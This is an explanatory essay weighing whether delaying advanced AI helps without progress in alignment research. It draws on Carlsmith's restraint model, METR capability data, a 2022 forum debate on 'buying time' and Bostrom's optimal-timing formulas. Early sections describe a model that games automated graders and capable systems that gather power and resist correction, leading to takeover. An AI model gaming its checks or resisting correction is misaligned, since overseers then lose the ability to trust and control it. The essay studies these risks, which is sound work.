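# Whether time bought by AI governance is wasted without progress in technical alignment

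## What is being delayed, and for what purpose

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train AI systems that grow more capable every year. Several say they want to build machines that outperform any person. The main benefit of slowing this work would be extra time. The argument over proposals to do so is partly political, about whether anyone could enforce a slowdown. It is also about whether five or ten more years would lower the risk if nobody learned how to make such machines safe.

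Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is far better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Most of the worry, and most of the case for delay, concerns superintelligence.

### The alignment problem

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Developers train a system by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well on some measure. Whatever goals the system has come out of this process rather than being written in directly, and the measure can reward the wrong thing. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter author Zvi complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, new in late November 2026, is very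 good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly and bad at working out what the user wanted. Users can catch a fault like that because they can still judge most of the work. Overseers of a system far more capable than themselves may be unable to tell good work from work that only looks good, and the system's good behaviour under test may not last once it has other options.

Some people also expect a catastrophe because money, computing power, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system whose goal differs from the intended one has a reason to gather them and to resist correction. If a superintelligence did so, people might be unable to stop it, and they could be killed or permanently lose control of their civilisation, with no second attempt. Many people find this speculative, and nobody knows how hard the problem is. Joe Carlsmith, a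 philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in his own name, has set out much of the framework for thinking about it. His *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* bases its definition on the two goals of avoiding loss of control and still getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Never building superintelligent AI would meet the first goal but give up much of the second.

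### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that skilled people are first timed on a set of tasks. A model then tries the same tasks, and a fitted curve estimates its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update of 20 November 2026, extended the measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons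 themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the statistics to allow for uncertainty in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

A second figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR's range for the true speed-up is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according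 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI's internal numbers are more modest. In *Research acceleration*, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rises from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Taken at face value, this means agents succeed about half the time on real research tasks that take a few hours, whereas the equivalent length for METR's tasks is about a week, roughly ten times longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap is widening. METR's update also shows a weakness in work that requires judgment. METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful,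 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is part of safety research, so this weakness matters more here than a capability chart would suggest.

### Ways to buy time

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, pausing or limiting AI development for the sake of safety. A pause stops the development of more capable systems for a set time or until a condition is met. A slowdown lets development continue at a lower pace. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that several must exercise together.

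A developer that is ahead of its rivals can act alone and use its lead for safety work. A company nine months ahead could, in principle, spend nine months on this work before anyone overtook it. This requires no treaty or law, but it provides no more time than the lead, and leads may be short if every company races to build one for later use.

Domestic regulation can slow all the companies in a country together. In the version Carlsmith describes, a company that wants to take the next dangerous step submits a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that the system or training run is acceptably safe. A neutral regulator then approves or rejects it. Governments already regulate nuclear power and commercial flight this way, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about doing the same for AI. Domestic rules would not stop rivals in other countries from continuing.

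Governments can also limit compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Inspectors can monitor compute because advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain, in which ASML and TSMC are central, and the data centres that house the chips are large and use a lot of power. Algorithms are harder to monitor. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over two years to match a leader who had stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic research too, while AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could keep such a pause effective for at least a few years,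 but he is much less confident that it could do so for decades.

An international agreement would cover the countries that domestic law cannot reach. Carlsmith uses a toy example to argue that incentives don't necessarily prevent countries from holding back. Suppose a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, the country has reason to rush too. Now suppose the eventual risk falls to 10% when neither rushes. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and holding back may well be the better choice even without a treaty to enforce it. This result depends on the 10% figure, which Carlsmith gets by assuming that going slower lowers the eventual risk. If the added years didn't reduce the risk, the safety argument for waiting together would disappear.

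Carlsmith also prefers restraint that applies afresh at each new level of capability, with a procedure for approving the next step, which he calls greenlighting, once the evidence is good enough. He thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause after which the race resumes as before. Under his model, the time has to produce evidence that an examiner can assess.

### Three factors, and "time for what?"

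*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) presents a simplified model of how well a civilisation copes with the alignment problem, in which restraint is one of three factors. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

Safety progress widens the range. As a quantity, it is the rate at which research lowers the probability that a given step in AI development ends in catastrophe. Risk evaluation covers the tests and forecasts that show where the frontier and the edge of the range lie. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise cross that edge. Carlsmith compares this to an expedition in a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts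 the slime, and risk evaluation is a weak torch. Restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear, but standing still does not melt the slime.

Safety progress in this sense covers more than alignment. Carlsmith includes work on an AI's motives, limits on its capabilities, incentives for it to cooperate, and "hardening" the outside world so that a rogue system could do less damage. A civilisation that made no progress on motives could still widen its safety range by the other means, at least for systems short of superintelligence.

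The model also shows what a delay can and cannot change. Carlsmith separates the difficulty of the problem, which nature sets, from the competence of the response. If *h* stands for a level of difficulty, the chance of getting through is

P(no catastrophe) = Σ P(*h*) × P(no catastrophe | *h*)

with the sum running over every level that might turn out to be the real one. No pause alters P(*h*). Extra time can only improve the second term, and it does most for problems of middling difficulty. On a very easy problem the term is already close to one. On a problem that people could not solve in any available time, it stays low unless they refrain from building superintelligence at all.

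In an appendix to his essay on restraint, Carlsmith asks what the extra time should be used for. His main answer is alignment research, preferably with AI systems doing much of it, since human researchers are few and slow. People could also try to raise human intelligence, or to copy human brains into software, and have the resulting minds work on alignment. They could strengthen the restraint regime itself, prepare for other risks such as engineered pandemics, or improve how societies reason, coordinate and later decide about advanced AI. He doubts that anyone could enforce a decision never to build superintelligence, because some development would get past any real restraint. If restraint is temporary and superintelligence is coming, someone has to do the alignment work before restraint ends.

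### From a neglected idea to a public demand

The objection that bought time might be wasted predates the recent calls for a slowdown. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, the researcher Katja Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down (Grace, 2022). She used "slowing" to cover a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to particular kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. One objection she had heard was that slowing AI is futile because "you'll probably just die a few years later". Another was that if safety work done well ahead of time is useless, delay does no harm but gains little. Grace suspected that people were treating any finite obstacle as zero, so that a temporary delay counted for nothing. That is a fair reply to the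 charge of futility, but it does not address the second objection, which depends on what researchers can accomplish before the dangerous systems exist.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for decades. By early 2024, its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability. They want a global halt and then smarter humans to work out alignment. This complicates the argument, because they want a great deal of time despite expecting little from today's alignment research. But their plan for safety still depends on alignment being solved, only by different people.

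By 2026 AI companies were also asking for more time. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Amodei's reasoning depends on safety work advancing during a slowdown.

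### Two strengths of the claim

People who say that time is wasted without alignment progress may mean either of two things. The strong claim is that delay is then worth nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence built in 2030 would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that it is delayed by ten years in which alignment research gets nowhere. Those years would matter to everyone who lived through them, but on the strong claim the chance of catastrophe in 2040 would still be 20%.

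The weak claim is that alignment progress makes delay more valuable. Suppose those ten years would cut the risk from 20% to 5% if alignment research went well, but only to 17% if it stalled, because governments would still learn to inspect AI projects and defences would still improve. The weak claim would then be true and the strong one false. Someone who accepts the weak claim can favour a pause even in a decade when alignment research goes badly, though probably a shorter one.

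The strong claim requires that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, and that only alignment affects the odds of it going well. Carlsmith largely accepts the first condition. His account of safety progress casts doubt on the second, since it includes limits on what AI systems can do and a world better defended against them. The force of this objection largely depends on whether such measures would work against a superintelligence or only against the weaker systems that come before it.

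## The argument that time and alignment research need each other

The claim that delay is worth nothing without alignment progress is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence sooner or later.
2. The danger, when that happens, is misalignment.
3. Only alignment research reduces this danger.
4. Extra years without progress in alignment research therefore change the date of a catastrophe but not its probability.

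The usual case for restraint starts from nearly the same premise. Carlsmith argues that safety progress takes time, so a civilisation with too little time before each new stage of AI development will eventually build something it can't control. He says opponents of restraint tend not to face this. In his view, if they admit that in some realistic scenarios people survive only by slowing down a lot, their plan for those scenarios is, in effect, to die. This objection holds only if the extra time is used for something that lowers the risk. His main candidate is alignment research, so his position is closer to the numbered argument than his support for restraint might suggest.

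The argument requires misalignment to be the only danger and research to be the only way to reduce it. If there are other dangers, a delay might still reduce those. If there are other ways to reduce misalignment risk, a delay might help even when research stalls. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez give an example of this second possibility in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). A company tests a new system, finds misaligned behaviour and decides not to release it. Nobody has learned how to align the system, but the company may have prevented a catastrophe. The three writers add that the world may be safe only temporarily. This is a serious limitation, because the same company or a rival will probably try again with a more capable system.

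A delay is also more likely to help if it can help in more than one way. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* counts at least eight conditions that Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends on, and the plan fails if any one of them fails. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working. A plan is safer when any one of several conditions is enough. For example, Google's plan could succeed if developers align the early AI system that helps with later ones, or if misalignment turns out to be easy to spot. A pause that is useful only for alignment research has no such alternative if that research fails.

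### How much the other risks matter

A simple model shows what difference it makes whether misalignment is the main danger or the only one. To come through safely, a civilisation has to avoid a catastrophe from misalignment. It also has to avoid the other catastrophes that might come with superintelligence, such as a war over it or a regime that uses it to take permanent control. If the two kinds of risk are independent,

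P(survival) = (1 − misalignment risk) × (1 − other risks)

Suppose misalignment risk is 20% and the other risks come to 10%. The chance of survival is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If alignment research gets nowhere during a ten-year delay but governments halve the other risks, the chance of survival rises by four percentage points, to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. On these figures, the strong claim is false.

If misalignment risk is 95%, the same success by governments raises survival from 4.5% to 4.75%, a gain of a quarter of a point. The gain always equals the fall in the other risks multiplied by the chance of avoiding misalignment:

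| Misalignment risk | Survival, other risks at 10% | Survival, other risks at 5% | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 90.25% | 4.75 |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 4 |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| 75% | 22.5% | 23.75% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 0.25 |

The strong claim is therefore nearly true for someone who is almost certain that alignment will fail, but plainly false for someone who thinks it will probably succeed. Two people who agree on what governments would achieve during a pause can still differ by a factor of sixteen on how valuable it would be.

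Informed people's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover differ widely, and they also depend on what everyone does. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations in order of decreasing political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for heavy investment in safety, and Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7%. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%. Halving the other risks from 10% to 5% would raise the chance of avoiding both takeover and those risks by 4.65 percentage points in Plan A, but by only 1.25 in Plan E. The gap between 7% and 75% doesn't measure the value of time alone, because Plan A has more effort as well as more years.

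In this model, progress on alignment and progress on other risks are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other. Halving misalignment risk from 20% to 10% adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival if other risks are at 10%, but only five if they are at 50%. Someone who expects a great-power war over AI should therefore value alignment research less, just as someone who expects misalignment should place less value on preventing the war.

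The model doesn't account for the possibility that a delay makes the other risks worse. Carlsmith observes that the distribution of power could easily deteriorate during a pause, whereas technical knowledge doesn't easily degrade over time. If the other risks rose from 10% to 15% over a decade in which alignment research stalled, the chance of survival would fall from 72% to 68%. The assumption that the two kinds of risk are independent is also doubtful. A government that learns to inspect AI projects might reduce both at once, because it could make developers use existing alignment methods.

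### Alignment methods that nobody uses

Researchers can solve a technical problem without reducing the risk. A safe method may need more computing power, take longer or produce a less capable system. Researchers call these disadvantages the alignment tax or safety tax, and a developer in a close race may refuse to accept them. Larsen and colleagues estimated that if OpenAI or DeepMind built human-level AI within the next few years, each measure on a list of safety proposals would have only about a 20% chance of being in use.

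Suppose, with invented figures, that a new method would cut misalignment risk from 50% to 10% if the leading developer adopted it. The risk falls only to 42% if the chance of adoption is 20%, but to 18% if the chance is 80%. The method is equally good in both cases, so the further drop of 24 percentage points comes from whatever made the developer more likely to adopt it, which might be a regulation, an agreement with rivals or enough time to do the extra work.

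Using several alignment methods together doesn't avoid this problem, because one method can make up for another's failure only if the two fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists a low willingness to accept the safety tax as a failure that can defeat several methods at once. A developer in too much of a hurry to use one time-consuming method will probably skip the others too.

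The essay by Larsen and colleagues presented the adoption of alignment proposals as a side benefit of buying time. TW123, who commented on the essay, thought it should be treated as a main benefit, since better coordination might determine whether companies adopted any proposals at all. TW123 also doubted that researchers could ever call the alignment problem solved, because there would always be more to do to make systems reliable. If so, developers will have to keep choosing between more safety and more speed, even after a pause that produces a good research result.

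How hard a method is to adopt, however, depends partly on research. Linch, another commenter, pointed out that if alignment were as easy as installing a free software package, every major company would do it, and might even be grateful. Time and research are therefore partly interchangeable, because better research makes a method easy enough for a hurried company to use, and more time lets a company use a harder one. They are still complements when there is no workable method at all, or no developer willing to put any resources into safety.

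Some technical work may even shorten the time available. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand from those that they overlook or find obscure. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, so solving it removes a reason to wait. That brings human-level AI closer while the obscure problems remain. On this view, work on the well-understood problems has little value and may do harm. The argument depends on leaders being willing to wait, which is doubtful in a race. If they would deploy anyway, solving the problem makes the system safer without bringing deployment forward.

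### Whether researchers should switch to buying time

If time and research are both necessary, people who care about safety have to decide which to work on. Larsen and colleagues used to encourage technical people to attack the central problems of alignment, but by November 2022 they had changed their minds. They estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were trying to solve alignment directly, and thought 50% would be better, with the other half working to buy time.

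They meant by this that researchers would organise meetings with staff at AI companies, build tests for dangerous behaviour and write papers that turn theoretical worries into concrete demonstrations. They reasoned that companies would publish fewer advances, cooperate more and hold back dangerous systems if they took the risk seriously and had clear steps available. A good part of this work is technical, so the choice was less stark than the essay's title suggests.

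Their main reason was that a one-year delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year, whereas someone who does research adds only their own work. They roughly estimated that an hour a researcher spent working toward a delay would produce 1.5 to 5 hours of alignment research, adjusted for quality, though they were already revising this estimate when they published it.

Emrik, who commented on Akash Wasil's copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed the multiplier as a formula. Take a person who does an average amount of research, *x* per year, and who has *n* years left before AI transforms the world. By doing research, this person contributes *x* × *n*. If the same person instead delays that AI by *m* years, all *p* researchers can use the extra years, and the gain is *x* × *m* × *p*. Buying time is the better choice when

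*m* × *p* > *n*

With 300 researchers and ten years left, the break-even delay is 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days, so a two-week delay is worth more than ten years of work by an average researcher. With two years left, the break-even delay falls to about two and a half days, although there is also less time to obtain a delay.

The formula counts only years of research, so it assumes the strong claim. If nobody is doing alignment research, *p* is zero and a delay of any length gains nothing. Larsen and colleagues' case for leaving research depended on other people staying in it, so they were not proposing delay as an alternative to alignment.

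For the same reason, the 12-day figure doesn't carry over to a large group. Moving from 80% to 50% would cut the number of researchers working directly on alignment from 240 to 150, out of 300. If all researchers were equally productive, those 150 would need 16 years to do what 240 would have done in ten. To compensate, the 90 who switched would together have to create a six-year delay, or about 24 days each. That is still modest per person, but six years is a very large delay for 90 people to bring about by holding meetings and publishing demonstrations.

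### Unequal researchers

Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. Suppose three of the 300 each accomplish a hundred times as much as any of the others. One of the other 297 could then make up for leaving research with a delay of about six days, but one of the top three would need a delay of about 20 months. The top three should stay in research, and most of the others could contribute more by giving them extra time. If the 90 people who switched had been doing only 5% of the field's work, the delay needed to make up for their leaving would drop from six years to about six months.

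This is the best argument for the large shift Larsen and colleagues wanted, but it relies on people knowing whether they have a reasonable chance of being among the best alignment researchers. They thought this is often easy to tell after 6 to 12 months of trying. But they conceded that among the top tenth of junior researchers, it is extremely hard to tell who will be exceptional, because alignment research gives poor feedback. Moving one person who would have been exceptional out of alignment research could lose more than many successful switches gain.

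Emrik doubted that advocacy is any more evenly distributed than research. Buying time requires social influence, and influence tends to go to people who already have it, so a few well-connected people might account for most of the delay. The average researcher would then have little to offer in either role. Emrik also pointed out that good research compounds. A useful idea can take years to spread and makes other people's work more efficient as it does, so early research is worth more than a simple count of years implies. Emrik had at first called the multiplier possibly the most important thing they had read on the forum. They later became much less optimistic about buying time but still thought it deserved investigation.

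The formula also treats extra time and extra people as equivalent, so a 10% increase in the number of researchers adds as much work as a 10% increase in the time left. One commenter expected delay to be hard, because many organisations would have to stop doing something they have strong reasons to do, and thought doubling a small research field would be comparatively easy. Buying time is therefore an alternative to recruiting researchers as well as to doing research.

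### The people working on capabilities

Linch objected that far more people were working to speed AI up than to align it. Linch had heard an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers and guessed that perhaps 30,000 people were advancing AI capabilities. On those numbers, buying time would be about 100 times less efficient than alignment research, so a person would need to be about 100 times better at buying time to justify switching to it.

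If 30,000 people need ten years to reach transformative AI, and progress depends only on how many of them are working, then persuading one of them to leave for good delays the result by 10/30,000 of a year, or about three hours. An average alignment researcher would have to persuade about a hundred people to leave to gain the 12 days needed to break even.

Emrik replied that the number of opponents cancels out, because opponents make both research and delay less likely to succeed. Linch disagreed, arguing that a company can adopt an alignment method without giving up its plans, while a request to hold off on building AGI goes directly against its interests. Linch added that such requests are less likely to succeed as more people have a stake in the outcome. Emrik agreed this was a fair point, and added that in a larger industry, good arguments can reach more people and government intervention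 has a greater effect.

Linch seems right that the number of people on the other side matters. Emrik's formula gives the value of a delay but leaves out the work needed to obtain one, which is affected by the size of the industry. But the figure of 100 applies to persuading people one at a time. A decision by a few executives, a limit on computing power or a licensing law affects thousands of developers at once. Max Clarke, a third commenter, suggested that fewer people push the frontier, perhaps 30 in alignment and 3,000 in capabilities. The other 270 alignment researchers might then do better by trying to influence the 3,000, though he stressed that this was a big "if". The argument is sensitive to these headcounts, which are all forum guesses from 2022.

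### Advocacy that backfires

A failed research project usually does no harm, but Clarke argued that a failed attempt to slow AI can make things worse by turning machine-learning researchers against later, better attempts. The *m* in Emrik's formula may therefore be negative. An attempt with a 60% chance of gaining a month and a 40% chance of losing one gains six days on average, half of what an average researcher needs. Clarke thought that inexperienced people should begin with low-risk work and that technical research was the better recommendation for most.

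The commenter habryka went further in a reply he described as a quick rant. He was considering working on buying time himself, but expected the world to get much worse if many people followed the essay's advice. He argued that telling people how powerful AGI will be mostly makes them want to help build it. In his view, talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence over them had mainly sped up progress. He also worried that a community devoted to advocacy would start to exaggerate and lose the ability to think clearly about alignment, which it would still have to solve. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo similarly counted the focus on technical alignment among the good things about the AI safety movement.

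Carlsmith uses nuclear power as a model for regulating AI, but Habryka saw it as a warning. Habryka claimed that heavy regulation of reactor design did not make reactors safer, and he expected laws requiring transparent AI to make AI less transparent. He gave little evidence for either claim. TW123 shared his worry about inexperienced people but replied that a better safety culture, with engineers who look for unexpected failures and distrust simple explanations of them, would help whether or not anyone slowed down.

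Technical research can backfire too. RobertM, another commenter, said that quite a lot of capability advances had come from efforts that began as alignment work, and gave OpenAI as an example. Jan Kulveit thought the essay had largely reinvented the existing field of AI governance, and that anyone it persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the more ambitious work. He wanted more people who understood both the technical and the strategic problem, and he worried that the proposed shift would instead bring in people who understood neither.

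Slowing the most cautious companies could also let a less cautious one get ahead. Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. He and his co-authors guessed the leading companies were more than six months ahead, which left some room to slow down. They also believed most of the danger came from not having a solution to alignment, so they would accept a lower chance that the company that wins the race uses a solution in exchange for a higher chance of finding one. This can be a poor trade. If the chance of finding a solution rises from 30% to 40% while the chance that the winner uses it falls from 50% to 40%, the chance that a solution is both found and used rises only from 15% to 16%.

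### Putting all the effort into a ban

Larsen and colleagues wanted half the field to stay in alignment research, but some advocates of restraint now think that people worried about AI should work almost entirely on an international ban. Yudkowsky and Soares came close to this position in 2024. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a treaty with strict monitoring and enforcement, and cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents. It argues that stopping the race would not be unrealistic if world leaders came to understand the danger.

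Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but rejects giving up technical research. He sees plausible scenarios, with and without a substantial slowdown, in which this research improves humanity's chances. It can also produce the evidence that persuades governments to act. He grants that someone highly confident that humanity survives only with a ban lasting several decades would have reason to concentrate on getting one, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident. Yudkowsky's view may be less absolute than the 2024 statement, since Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI systems.

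A strategy that will probably fail may still be worth pursuing, as Carlsmith himself says about restraint. The choice depends on how much additional effort changes the outcome. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lasting ban has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 60%. Work that made the ban one percentage point more likely would add 0.55 points to the chance of survival. If the same effort put into alignment raised that chance by one point in the 90% of cases without a ban, it would add 0.9 points and be the better choice. If it raised the chance by only a tenth of a point in those cases, it would add 0.09 points, and working on the ban would be much better. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the smaller gain from alignment work, so on their view the case for concentrating on a ban follows quite directly.

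In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark divided the AI safety community into two camps, those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race at all (Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*). *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply from October 2025, objected that stopping the race and making a race safer are not opposed. Its author, who is pessimistic about alignment, was moving into coordination work after about three and a half years of research because they thought too little time was left. The post also argues that far more funding goes to making a race safe than to stopping one, so an extra contribution to stopping it may do more good, even if stopping it seems less likely to succeed. This supports shifting the balance toward stopping the race, though the balance would have to change again if funding followed the advice.

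Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, which assume much less political will and much less time for safety work than Plan A. He estimates that Plan A is far safer than a world without serious effort, but people inside AI companies may be able to improve outcomes under Plans C and D without waiting for an international agreement. Someone who thinks that only a decades-long ban can succeed would see little use in this work.

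The likely length of a ban therefore matters a great deal to the dispute. Carlsmith estimates that the human intelligence enhancement Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on would probably take more than a decade with biological methods. If he is also right to doubt that a pause could last for decades, a ban that replaced technical research could end before the smarter researchers were ready, with no progress made on alignment.

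## How long a delay is worth its cost

During a pause, even one that every country observed, people would go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still happen. This background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes that safe advanced AI might remove. A delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than people lose to background risk while they wait. Whether it does depends on how fast safety improves, so one can calculate what a delay is worth when safety doesn't improve at all.

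The philosopher Nick Bostrom works through this calculation in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die first. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

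### Bostrom's model

In the simplest version with a choice of dates, somebody could launch superintelligence today and has to decide how long to wait. The initial risk, *p*, is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. The rate of safety progress, *s*, is the proportion by which this risk falls each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and to 40.5% after two. Bostrom counts other precautions as well as alignment research toward this rate.

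Background mortality, *m*, is the yearly chance of dying from anything else. Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, which gives people an average of 40 more years. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and average life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

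(1 − e^(−*mt*)) / *m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*st*)) × 1,400

more years. The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best delay is the value of *t* that makes the total largest.

### When to stop waiting

Because the 1,400 years count for so much more than the 40, the years before launch can usually be left out. The aim is then to maximize e^(−*mt*)(1 − *p*e^(−*st*)), the chance that someone alive today lives until the launch and survives it.

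Suppose the risk has fallen to *P*. Waiting slightly longer lowers it at the rate *sP*. It also costs *m*(1 − *P*), because some people die who would have benefited from a launch, though they would have benefited only if it went well. Waiting pays while the gain is larger than the cost, and the two are equal when

*P* = *m* / (*m* + *s*)

So the rule is to wait until the risk falls to *m*/(*m* + *s*), and to launch at once if it is already lower. The wait takes ln(*p*/*P*)/*s* years. For an initial risk of 50% and background mortality of 2.5%, this simplified arithmetic comes close to the waits in Bostrom's own table:

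| Safety progress, *s* | Risk at which to launch | Simplified wait | Bostrom's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% (risk is already lower) | none | none |
| 10% | 20% | 9.2 years | 9.4 years |
| 100% | 2.4% | 3.0 years | between 1.7 and 3.9 years |

The small differences have two causes. Bostrom's appendix includes the years before launch, which lowers the threshold slightly, to (*m* − *m*₁)/(*m* + *s*), where *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. He also gives progress as the percentage by which risk falls each year, whereas *s* is a continuous rate. A continuous rate of 100% cuts the risk by 63% a year, so it falls between his entries for 50% and 90%.

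His formula also shows an error in the table. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the wait for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year and got about 31.4 years, not the 14.3 in the table.

### Why fast and slow progress both favour a short wait

If safety progress is fast, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. If progress is slow, each year of waiting loses more lives than it saves. At an initial risk of 50%, progress has to exceed 2.5% a year before any wait is worthwhile. The longest worthwhile wait is a little over nine years, when progress is about 8% a year. On these assumptions, no steady rate of progress would justify a 20-year pause.

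Long waits are optimal only when the initial risk is high. In Bostrom's table, the optimal wait at an initial risk of 99% is 35.5 years if safety improves by 1% a year and 58.1 years if it improves by 0.1% a year. At an initial risk of 5%, it is best to launch immediately unless progress is very fast, and even then the optimal wait is only several months.

A short delay can still be very valuable. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, waiting nine years raises a living person's chance of reaching and surviving the launch from 50% to 64%. With progress of 100% a year, waiting three years raises it to 90%. This supports the weak claim that alignment progress makes delay more valuable, but faster progress also shortens the delay needed.

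### If safety makes no progress

If *s* is zero, the years before launch can no longer be ignored. The formula for life expectancy becomes

40 + e^(−*mt*) × [1,400(1 − *p*) − 40]

Delay changes only the factor e^(−*mt*), which shrinks as the delay grows. If the bracket is positive, waiting shrinks a benefit, so it is best to launch now. If the bracket is negative, waiting shrinks a loss, so it is best never to launch. The bracket changes sign at a risk of about 97%.

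Suppose the risk is 50% and will stay there. Launching now gives people an average of 700 more years of life, while launching in ten years gives about 554, because about a fifth of the people alive now would die first. If the risk stays at 99% instead, launching now gives only 14 years, a ten-year delay gives almost 20, and never launching gives 40. The ten-year delay then adds nearly six years to the average person's life, even if nobody learns anything about alignment, because people live longer before the launch.

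In this model, therefore, the strong claim that delay without alignment progress is worth nothing is exactly true only when the risk is about 97%. Such a delay does more harm than good if the risk is lower, and is worthwhile if the risk is higher. Yudkowsky and Soares consider catastrophe almost certain, so they have good reason to want a delay whether or not research succeeds.

The 97% threshold also depends on very optimistic assumptions about what superintelligence would provide. If it raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. If it provided the full 1,400 years but people valued each year of life 3% less for every year they had to wait for it, putting that discount into Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 44%. In either case, people who think catastrophe is only somewhat more likely than not could favour delay even if safety research made no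 progress.

Bostrom tests several such assumptions. For an initial risk of 50%, his results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | 3% discount | 3% discount, life after launch twice as good | Same, with each extra year worth less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | launch now | never launch | launch now | launch now |
| 0.1% | launch now | 142.3 years | launch now | 1.9 years |
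| 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
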